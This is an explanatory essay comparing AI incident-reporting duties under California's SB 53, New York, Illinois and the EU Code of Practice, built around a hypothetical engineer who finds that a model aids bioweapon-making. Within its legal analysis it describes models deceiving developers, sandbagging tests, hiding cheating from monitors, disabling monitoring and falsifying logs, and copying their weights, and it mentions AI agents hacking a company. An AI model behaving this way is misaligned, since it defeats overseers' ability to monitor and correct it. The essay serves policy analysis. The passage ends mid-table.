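# Who should report dangerous AI models: developers' legal duties and employees' moral duties

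## The question and the people involved

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the AI models that require the most computing power. Since 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required these companies to publish information about the dangers of their models and to report certain incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. All of these put duties on companies. SB 53 also protects many of the people who work for them if they report a danger, but it does not require any of them to do so.

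In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, an opinion piece that the publication Transformer ran in late 2025, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch wrote that SB 53 gives developers a legal responsibility to report whether their models pose a risk to the population, and gives employees "a far greater moral responsibility" to say what the risks are. They thought this was the wrong way round. Both work on behalf of whistleblowers. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders with concerns, and Ganz leads research on whistleblowing in AI. They still want the law to rely less on whistleblowers.

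A statute cannot create a moral duty, but they argue that SB 53 leaves a gap that only an employee acting on conscience is likely to fill. The gap is somewhat narrower than their contrast suggests, because a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, so the public learns something about the risks. But the act does not itself require the developer to revise that assessment when someone later discovers a new risk, and in that case it is hard to decide who should speak.

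### The safety engineer

Suppose an engineer works on safety at a large AI developer. Three weeks after the company releases a model, she finds that it gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The assessment the company published at release does not mention this. Nobody has come to harm.

The case is invented, but the worry behind it is current. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make biological weapons.

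How the law treats her discovery depends on two definitions in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form do not count.

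The engineer's finding probably qualifies under the act, though she has to make some judgments. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of the act, objects that the exact harm from a new and probabilistic risk is extremely difficult to determine, and that a danger to 49 people would seem not to qualify under the act's wording. With a biological weapon, the number of victims is perhaps easier to judge than the other two things she has to decide, which are whether the help is "expert-level" and whether a determined person could have got it from a library.

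A critical safety incident is something narrower, and developers must report it to the state. The act lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
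- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception by the model can qualify as a critical safety incident before anyone has suffered harm. A model that answers a question about pathogens too helpfully has not deceived anyone, so there has been no critical safety incident, even though the engineer has very likely found a catastrophic risk.

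She has identified the danger, meaning she has noticed it exists. She has not yet disclosed it, which would mean telling someone outside the company who can act on it. Telling her manager is not disclosure in this sense, although California law can protect that conversation too. One person may identify a danger and another disclose it. An engineer may find a problem that the company's lawyers then report, and a journalist may reveal a danger they could never have recognised in a test log.

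The condition that the listener can act matters more than it may seem to, because an engineer who doesn't expect to be understood has less reason to report a concern. In a survey of frontier lab employees by Koch's organisation, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. This is weak evidence about the workforce as a whole, since Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, and people who respond to a whistleblowing group may well be warier than their colleagues.

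### Developers, employees and outside investigators

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI qualified as large. The number has very likely grown since then, as models have become larger.

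As an organization, the developer knows more about its model than anyone else does, including how it was trained, what internal tests found, which safeguards are in place and how customers use it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as building on this knowledge. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and it empowers public bodies to check what they say. The developer can also withdraw the model, restrict access or add a filter, and it decides which outsiders may examine unreleased systems. But it has a lot to lose from a candid report, which may put off customers, help a competitor or invite a lawsuit.

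But a company knows only what somebody in it has noticed and passed on. If the engineer keeps her finding to herself, the developer knows about it only in a very weak sense. This problem is most acute when a developer uses a model internally, before releasing it or without ever releasing it, because hardly anyone but the staff can then observe what the model does.

An employee usually sees only part of the problem, sometimes in more detail than the executives do. The engineer understands her own test very well but may not know whether another team is already working on a fix. She cannot take the model offline, only tell people about it, and if she tells anyone outside the company, she may lose her job and perhaps her career, since the industry is small.

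How far the law protects her depends on her role. SB 53 defines "covered employees" as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees are protected when they report a violation. LawAI finds the definition of covered employees unclear. It could include anyone who works on information security, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The engineer would probably be covered on either reading, but a salesperson who came across the same output might not be. Contractors are generally not protected, although LawAI points out that frontier companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

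Outside investigators are the evaluators, auditors, regulators, journalists and academic researchers who examine a developer's models or conduct without working for it. What they can learn depends on their access. Anyone with an account can question a released model but cannot see its training or internal logs. Evaluators may see more, on the developer's terms. When OpenAI let researchers study how its AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, in 2026, the researchers agreed not to investigate how effective the firm's safeguards had been, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

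Outsiders can publish what they find, and a state attorney general can sue, but they have little power over the model itself. LawAI notes that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Ganz and Koch nevertheless rank evaluation organisations as the best-placed overseers after insiders, because they do not face the same conflict of interest. Evaluators still risk losing their access and contracts, and a non-disclosure agreement can forbid them to speak. Legislators removed whistleblower protection for evaluators from SB 53 shortly before it passed.

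### Duties, protections and promises

It is easy to run together several kinds of obligation and permission here, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart.

A reporting duty is a legal obligation on a developer to give specified information to a public body or publish it, with a penalty for failing to do so. In California, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

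A duty to speak is a moral obligation on an individual who knows of a danger. No court enforces it, and an engineer who says nothing does not violate SB 53. Whether her silence is morally wrong might depend on how serious the danger is, whether the company is already dealing with it, and how much speaking would harm her.

Whistleblower protection forbids an employer to punish someone for a disclosure, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose. California's general rule, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 added section 1107.1, which protects covered employees who report catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm comparing the statutes, describes provisions in Illinois and Connecticut that closely track California's. The final New York act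 leaves whistleblower protection out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A reader could understandably mistake these protections for a duty, because the findings at the head of SB 53 describe them as a key instrument of transparency, and the legislature was evidently counting on some employees to use them.

Before SB 53, the major developers had already voluntarily published frameworks that describe how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. The legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and gave this as its reason for making reporting mandatory. Promises in a framework can now be legally binding, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If the engineer's company had promised in its framework to notify the state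 of any dangerous capability it found after release, failing to do so would be a violation, and any employee, covered or not, would be protected in reporting it.

### From the SB 1047 veto to the present laws

California's first attempt went further. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, to undergo yearly outside audits and to maintain a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill would give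 the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and incident reporting. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. It dropped the mandatory audits and the kill switch but kept a threshold based on computing power, similar to the feature Newsom had criticised. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 and restored the yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The European Union developed its AI Act, which covers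 general-purpose models, in parallel. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed by issuing an executive order, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

### The competing answers

One answer puts the main burden on developers by widening their duty to report. Ganz and Koch want the Office of Emergency Services to specify in detail what companies must assess and report, so that employees would still be free to report the worst risks but would no longer need to. Another answer is that an employee who knows of a grave danger ought to disclose it, whatever the statute requires of the employer. Illinois's audits and California's certification law give more of the work to outsiders, though how much outsiders can do depends on how much they are able to notice.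 Another option is to divide the duty between the organisation and the individual, as nuclear power, aviation and medicine have done in different ways.

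## What the law requires developers to report

SB 53 requires developers to produce certain documents at each release or on a regular schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. When someone discovers a danger three weeks after a release, as the engineer did, the company must disclose it only if one of these two requirements covers it.

### Frameworks, model reports and internal use

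The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics. The topics include the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model is dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how it handles risks from internal use, such as a model circumventing oversight.

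The legislature let companies choose their own standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company must explain how it sets its thresholds, but it may set them where it likes.

A company must follow its published framework, but it can change the framework without official approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A promise in the framework to tell the state about newly discovered dangers would therefore bind the company only until the company removed it.

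The second document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. Many companies already publish a "system card" describing each new model, and a system card that includes this information meets the requirement.

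Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is clearly sensible for biological weapons, since a complete account of what the model got right would help an attacker.

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that only the company's own staff use needs no transparency report. A large developer must, however, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public, and the California Assembly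 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this requirement among the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns.

Because the developer has to summarise "any" assessments it has made, a company that made none in a given quarter would arguably have nothing to send. But its framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and if the framework committed the company to an assessment that quarter, skipping it would be a violation.

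SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. These rules don't by themselves require a company to disclose anything.

Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of these duties, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a tenth of what an earlier version of the bill allowed. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the largest developers it is a far smaller share, although one episode might involve several violations. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents but face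 no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened, so some serious events are left out. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. Losing control of a model is also not reportable in itself if no harm follows. Some of these limits were added late, through amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says narrowed certain categories to events that "actually result in harm".

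The remaining harm-based category, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", is harder to interpret, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If someone makes a weapon with a model's help and it kills three people, then on a narrow reading the catastrophic risk has not materialised, because the harm fell short of the threshold. On a broader reading, any harm counts if it comes from a danger that could have reached that scale. The broader reading seems better, though a company's lawyers could defend the narrow one. The California Legislature justified incident reporting by saying that authorities should hear promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks", and it told courts to construe the act liberally.

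The fourth kind of incident, deception by the model, has five elements, and an event must satisfy every one of them.

- **The model uses deceptive techniques.** The act does not define these. An ordinary mistake presumably doesn't qualify, since "technique" suggests that the deception serves some end.
- **It uses them against its developer.** A model that lies to a customer, or to the operators of a website it is breaking into, has not met this condition unless it also deceives the company that made it.
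- **It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** Altering a log to hide an action would qualify. A model that falsely tells an engineer it has finished a task has deceived her, but it may not have subverted any control.
- **It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** Researchers often build artificial situations that tempt a model to deceive, and a developer need not report a model for giving in. The exception is narrower than it first looks, though. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of its biological knowledge, the test was designed to measure knowledge rather than to elicit deception, so the exception arguably does not apply.
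- **The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** The act gives no baseline against which to measure the increase.

The last element leaves the most room for judgement. Suppose a model hides from its monitors that it cheated on a coding task. Safety teams might disagree about whether this is evidence that the model could evade control when the stakes were higher, or a nuisance that has no bearing on mass casualties. The developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides the risk has not materially increased, it does not file a report. The Hugging Face incident in 2026 was an early test of where the threshold lies.

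A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not require developers to warn of every imminent, grave danger.

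The report can be very short. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The act doesn't require the developer to explain the cause, describe its response or report again later, although it may file an amended report. Members of the public can use the same channel. The office must review reports from developers and may review the public's. It keeps individual reports confidential, and from January 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information.

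### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's final text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It requires a framework that describes the company's practices "in detail", and it raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for a repeated violation. The most important difference is that a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has.

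According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only when an incident had definitively taken place, but legislative leaders won the stricter rule in negotiations. The change in the trigger may matter more than the twelve-day difference in the deadlines. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company can investigate for weeks before it concludes that it has discovered anything. Under New York's rule, the deadline may start running while the company is still investigating.

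The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and sets the same $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Illinois also requires independent audits. Neither state broadened the four kinds of incident that must be reported, so their officials will hear about the same limited set of events as California's, but sooner.

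The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) details one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and has compared the four regimes. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the act by other adequate means.

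Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt.

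The first report must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must contain a root-cause analysis that identifies the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and the safeguards that failed. It must also mention patterns the company noticed in monitoring, such as data on near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not.

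| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties apply since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Incidents to report | Four kinds, three of which require harm | Same four | Same four | Serious incidents, by type of harm |
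| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Clock starts | On discovering the incident | On determination or reasonable belief | On reasonable belief | On awareness of the model's involvement, including reasonable suspicion |
| Imminent danger to life from an incident | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
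| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, internal use or not | Same | Same | Chain of events, harm, model's role, response; later a root-cause analysis |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report |
| Revising a risk assessment after release | Only with a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same | When new evidence materially undermines it |

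The last row matters more to the engineer than the deadlines. Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. This report contains much more than a Californian summary. The English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

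The company must also keep this report accurate. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report. The Code's examples of such grounds include near misses and evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. Even without such grounds, a company must generally send an updated report every six months for its most capable models.

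### Which rules are in force in December 2026

Only California's and the European Union's rules apply now. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), a copy of the statute checked in late October, still gives that date, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same date for the Illinois act.

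SB 53's reporting rules appear to be unchanged since the legislature passed them. In May 2026, the legal database Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section on incidents matched the original, and METR described the same definitions and deadlines when it updated its comparison on 28 July. An ordinary bill passed later in the 2026 session would not take effect until January 2027.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed several parts of the act in the summer of 2026. The National Law Review reported that it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) adds that the regulation expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers.

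No federal law appears to have displaced any of the state acts. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three acts let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own, once the state has designated that federal rule. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

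### The safety engineer under each regime

Suppose the engineer makes her discovery on 1 March 2027, when all four sets of rules will apply. The company has signed the Code and sells the model in Europe. She tells her manager, and the company confirms that the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. Nobody has used it that way yet.

In California, the company does not have to tell anyone. There has been no harm and no deception, so the finding is not a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour rule does not apply however alarming the finding is. New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines but use the same definitions, so the company does not have to report there either. A company would have to report the finding only if its own framework promised to notify the state.

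In Europe, the company must repeat its risk assessment and update its Model Report, because the engineer has shown that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for this, with no fixed deadline for management to approve the update. Once the update has the necessary internal approvals, the company has five business days to give the AI Office the new version. If management approves it on Monday 15 March, the AI Office must have it by Monday 22 March.

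The European duty also depends on the company becoming aware of the problem. If the engineer tells no one, it is doubtful that the company counts as aware.

Now suppose that on 5 April the company learns that someone has used the model to make a toxin, and that three people have died. The company must send the AI Office a first report within ten days, by 15 April. Whether it must also report to the American states depends on how one reads "materialization of a catastrophic risk". On the broader reading, it must report to New York and Illinois by 8 April and to California by 20 April, and if the poisoner is still at large with more of the toxin, it must alert the police or another suitable authority by 6 April. On the narrower reading, the company could have no duty under SB 53 to report the deaths to California, even if they happened there and it had reported them to the European authorities.

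The comparison changes if the engineer instead discovers on 1 March that the model, during ordinary work inside the company, disabled a monitoring tool and falsified the logs to conceal it. If this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, it is a critical safety incident even though nobody has been harmed. The company must report it in New York and Illinois by 4 March and in California by 16 March. The Code has no deadline specifically for deception, and the company would have no serious incident to report under it unless the model also copied its own weights, which counts as a cybersecurity breach, or caused some other listed harm. The company would probably have to treat the episode as a near miss and revise its Model Report, but that could take weeks.

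### Must a developer report a danger before anyone is harmed?

Ganz and Koch argue that SB 53 leaves it to whistleblowers alone to report concrete catastrophic risks from released models. They write that until harm has occurred, a developer need not report the specifics of a risk, update its assessment when it discovers a new risk, or act on a danger likely to cause harm.

They are right about updates. The duty to publish an assessment arises when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, and learning something new about a model does not modify it. Oddly, this means that a company that leaves the model unchanged after the engineer's finding does not have to publish anything, but one that retrains it may change it enough to need a new transparency report with a new summary.

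The ban on false statements helps only a little. The company's original assessment was presumably reasonable and made in good faith, so the later discovery doesn't make it a violation. The Attorney General would have a plausible case if an executive read the engineer's results in March and then told customers in April that the model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons. But the company could avoid that risk by not discussing the subject.

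The claim is somewhat too strong about the specifics of a risk. A large developer must publish the results of its assessments, not just the fact that it made them, and a summary that left out the main finding could be misleading. But the company decides what to assess and how much detail to give, and it may redact the rest on public safety grounds. Readers of an honest report could learn that a model had reached the company's threshold for biological risk without learning much about what the model could do.

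SB 53 does not impose a general duty to act on a danger either. A large developer has to carry out the mitigations its framework describes, so the act would require it to withdraw a model after a finding like the engineer's only if its framework had promised that.

The internal-use summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to a continuing duty, since they recur every quarter, "with written updates, as appropriate", even if no harm has occurred. Ganz and Koch account for them by limiting their argument to externally deployed AI. The summaries cover risks from the company's own use of its models. The engineer is worried about what a member of the public might do with a released model, so the company could properly omit her finding, even if her colleagues use the same model every day.

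The deception category is an exception to the claim that reporting starts only after harm, and it applies to both released and internal models. But it covers only deception, so it doesn't apply to a model that openly helps a user make a weapon, which is the case Ganz and Koch seem to have had in mind.

That description was not about the European rules and does not fit them. A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office detailed results, revise them if they prove wrong, and add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. These duties apply before anyone is hurt. The main American developers have signed, so most of them must already give the AI Office the information that California does not require. The Code has no provision for passing it on to California, and a company must publish a summary only if needed to assess or mitigate the risk.

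California would probably have to amend SB 53 to require reports of newly discovered dangers. Ganz and Koch thought the state could close part of this gap without a new law, because they read SB 53 as letting the Office of Emergency Services specify the details of the required assessments, but that power is hard to find in the statute. The developer writes the framework that governs its assessments and specifies its own schedule for the internal-use summaries. The office runs the channels through which developers submit their reports, could perhaps ask for more on its forms, and can adopt regulations that recognise equivalent federal rules. New York's legislature did grant something like the power Ganz and Koch describe. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency, so New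 York might be able to require reports of newly discovered dangers by regulation from 2027.

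## The case for putting the main burden on developers

The argument for requiring developers to report newly discovered dangers starts with the fact that the company chose to build and sell the model, holds most of the evidence about what it can do, can repair or withdraw it, and can afford the cost. An employee such as the safety engineer has some of the evidence, but little control over the model and far less money.

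### The developer's position and the employee's

An employee considering whether to report a danger can get free legal and technical advice from charities, including Koch's own, and must then decide whether to risk her livelihood. Ganz and Koch think that for dangers on this scale, the ability to report "should not depend on charity" or on people willing to lose their jobs.

Part of their case is about fairness. Whoever creates a risk for profit ought to pay to find out how large it is, and ought to tell the people exposed to it. The engineer is not wholly innocent, since she draws a salary and perhaps owns shares in the company. But she didn't decide to release the model, and she probably couldn't have stopped it.

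The rest of the case is practical. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written before any American state had a law of this kind, proposed that developers report the results of risk assessments made before and after release, near misses, and any evidence of dangerous capabilities, including biological ones. Government experts could then propose further tests or restrictions. The engineer could give officials her own test results, but they would also want to know how the company trained the model, which safeguards it had in place and how many customers had asked similar questions, and only the company can put all of that together.

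A company that reports a dangerous model can also fix it. If the engineer reports it to the state, officials must rely on the company to fix it, and California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make it do so. The company can also withstand the consequences of a report far better than the engineer, who might never work in the industry again.

None of this makes developers' reports reliable, so anyone who wants to put the burden on developers needs a way to check what they report.

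### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues based their answer for California partly on the history of tobacco and oil. By the 1950s, published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Cigarette companies confirmed the link in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. When Congress first required a warning in the 1960s, they lobbied to keep it to a single line. Lawsuits eventually made their internal documents public, and under a 1998 settlement the companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

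Companies in both industries identified the danger and did not disclose it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that developers should have to publish what they know about their models, and that independent bodies should verify it, because the tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when good evidence was available.

These cases are good evidence that companies will keep quiet if the law allows it, but they can't show what would have happened under a duty to report. A cigarette company that had to hand over its research might have commissioned less of it.

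The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, published in November 2026, gives a further reason for building the law around disclosure. Legislators risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law gives them evidence for later rules. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. Contributors to the report now work for both the government and a developer. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the earlier California study, has joined Anthropic.

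### What should trigger a report

If developers are to carry the burden, the law has to specify which findings they must report. Under SB 53, that mostly depends on whether anyone has been hurt. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) propose that it depend instead on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risk. They suggest a finding should qualify if it is unexpected, if it points to advanced capabilities in a field such as biology or cybersecurity, or if it reveals a failure of safety or security.

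The engineer's finding would qualify on all of these grounds, because the company's published assessment had missed the problem, the problem concerns biological weapons, and the safeguards did not stop it.

Arnold and Llerena also object to the logic of the present wording. Before a developer must report deception by a model, someone has to establish that the model deceived the company and that the episode demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. Often nobody can establish this without an investigation, which the report is supposed to start. They would have companies file short reports about a wide range of events, and keep narrow definitions for reports that take a lot of work. They would also give an agency the power to ask follow-up questions, such as how the company detected the problem, how long it took to respond and whether it had seen earlier signs.

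A trigger based on surprise would be harder to apply than one based on injuries, because a company would have to guess what officials already know. Its safety staff may have watched a capability grow for months and no longer find it remarkable, even though it would surprise outsiders. Officials might also receive so many minor reports that they overlook a serious one. Arnold and Llerena would let the agency adjust the categories by regulation and drop kinds of event once they are well understood. This could work well, but only if the agency has enough expertise to know what is surprising.

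### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

The main objection to relying on developers is that a company has to report only what it knows, so it can avoid an awkward report by not finding out. This objection applies more to a broad duty than to a narrow one. Under SB 53, the company would not have to report the result of the engineer's test, so it would have little legal reason to stop her from running it. If the state did require a report, a manager might prefer that she work on something else.

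*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this problem for consumer products. In its model, many firms each sell a different product that may harm customers. No firm knows at first how harmful its product is, but each can pay to find out, at a cost that varies between firms. Customers buy less of a product if they expect it to harm them. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that learns how harmful its product is must tell customers. Under voluntary disclosure, it can keep quiet, and customers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never investigated.

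Suppose, using numbers invented for this example, that a product is equally likely to do any amount of harm from 0 to 100 units, and that half the firms have tested their products. Firms with good results publish them, which makes silence look suspicious. Customers who reason correctly will expect a silent firm's product to do about 59 units of harm, compared with an average of 50 for all products. A firm that discovers its product does 80 units of harm will therefore stay silent, because customers will then expect only 59. They will also expect 59 from an untested product, although untested products average only 50.

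Voluntary disclosure encourages testing in two ways: a firm can conceal a bad result, and it is worse off if it has no result to show. Mandatory disclosure removes both incentives, so firms gather less information, although the information they do have is put to better use. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can be better for society, depending on the circumstances, but they found no simple general condition for deciding between them.

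When voluntary disclosure works better than mandatory disclosure, it is because firms test more, find more good results and publish them, so customers buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. Firms still keep the bad results hidden. That is a poor tradeoff when the product is a model that may help someone make a weapon, because officials need to know about the bad results. Most victims of such a weapon would not be the developer's customers either, so lower demand for the model would not protect them.

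On the other hand, the firms in the model can't make a product safer after testing it, whereas AI developers often can. If a developer finds a danger and fixes it, the public is safer even if nobody outside the company learns of it. A reporting duty that discouraged testing would lose that benefit, so the objection is more serious for AI than the original analysis suggests.

Liability can change which disclosure rule is better. If firms must pay for all the harm their products do, however careful they were, customers expect full compensation and stop worrying about the risk. Polinsky and Shavell show that the two disclosure rules are then equivalent. If firms must pay only when they have been careless, they take enough care to avoid paying, and the original problem returns.

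### A worked example

A simpler model, not from Polinsky and Shavell, shows how the incentive might work for an AI developer deciding whether to run a test. Let p be the chance that the AI model has a danger the test would find, L the developer's own loss if it misses the danger, R the developer's cost of handling the danger once found, and c the cost of the test.

If the company doesn't test, it expects to lose p × L. If it does, it pays c for the test and expects to pay p × R for handling what it finds. Testing is the cheaper choice only if c + pR is less than pL, or in other words if

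p(L − R) > c.

Suppose that p is 0.1, L is $50 million and c is $2 million. Without a reporting duty, R is $20 million, the cost of repairing the model and restricting access to it. A duty to report publicly raises R to $35 million by adding the costs of lawsuits, lost customers and questions from officials.

| Situation ($ millions) | R | Expected gain from testing | Cost of testing | Does it test? |
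|---|---|---|---|---|
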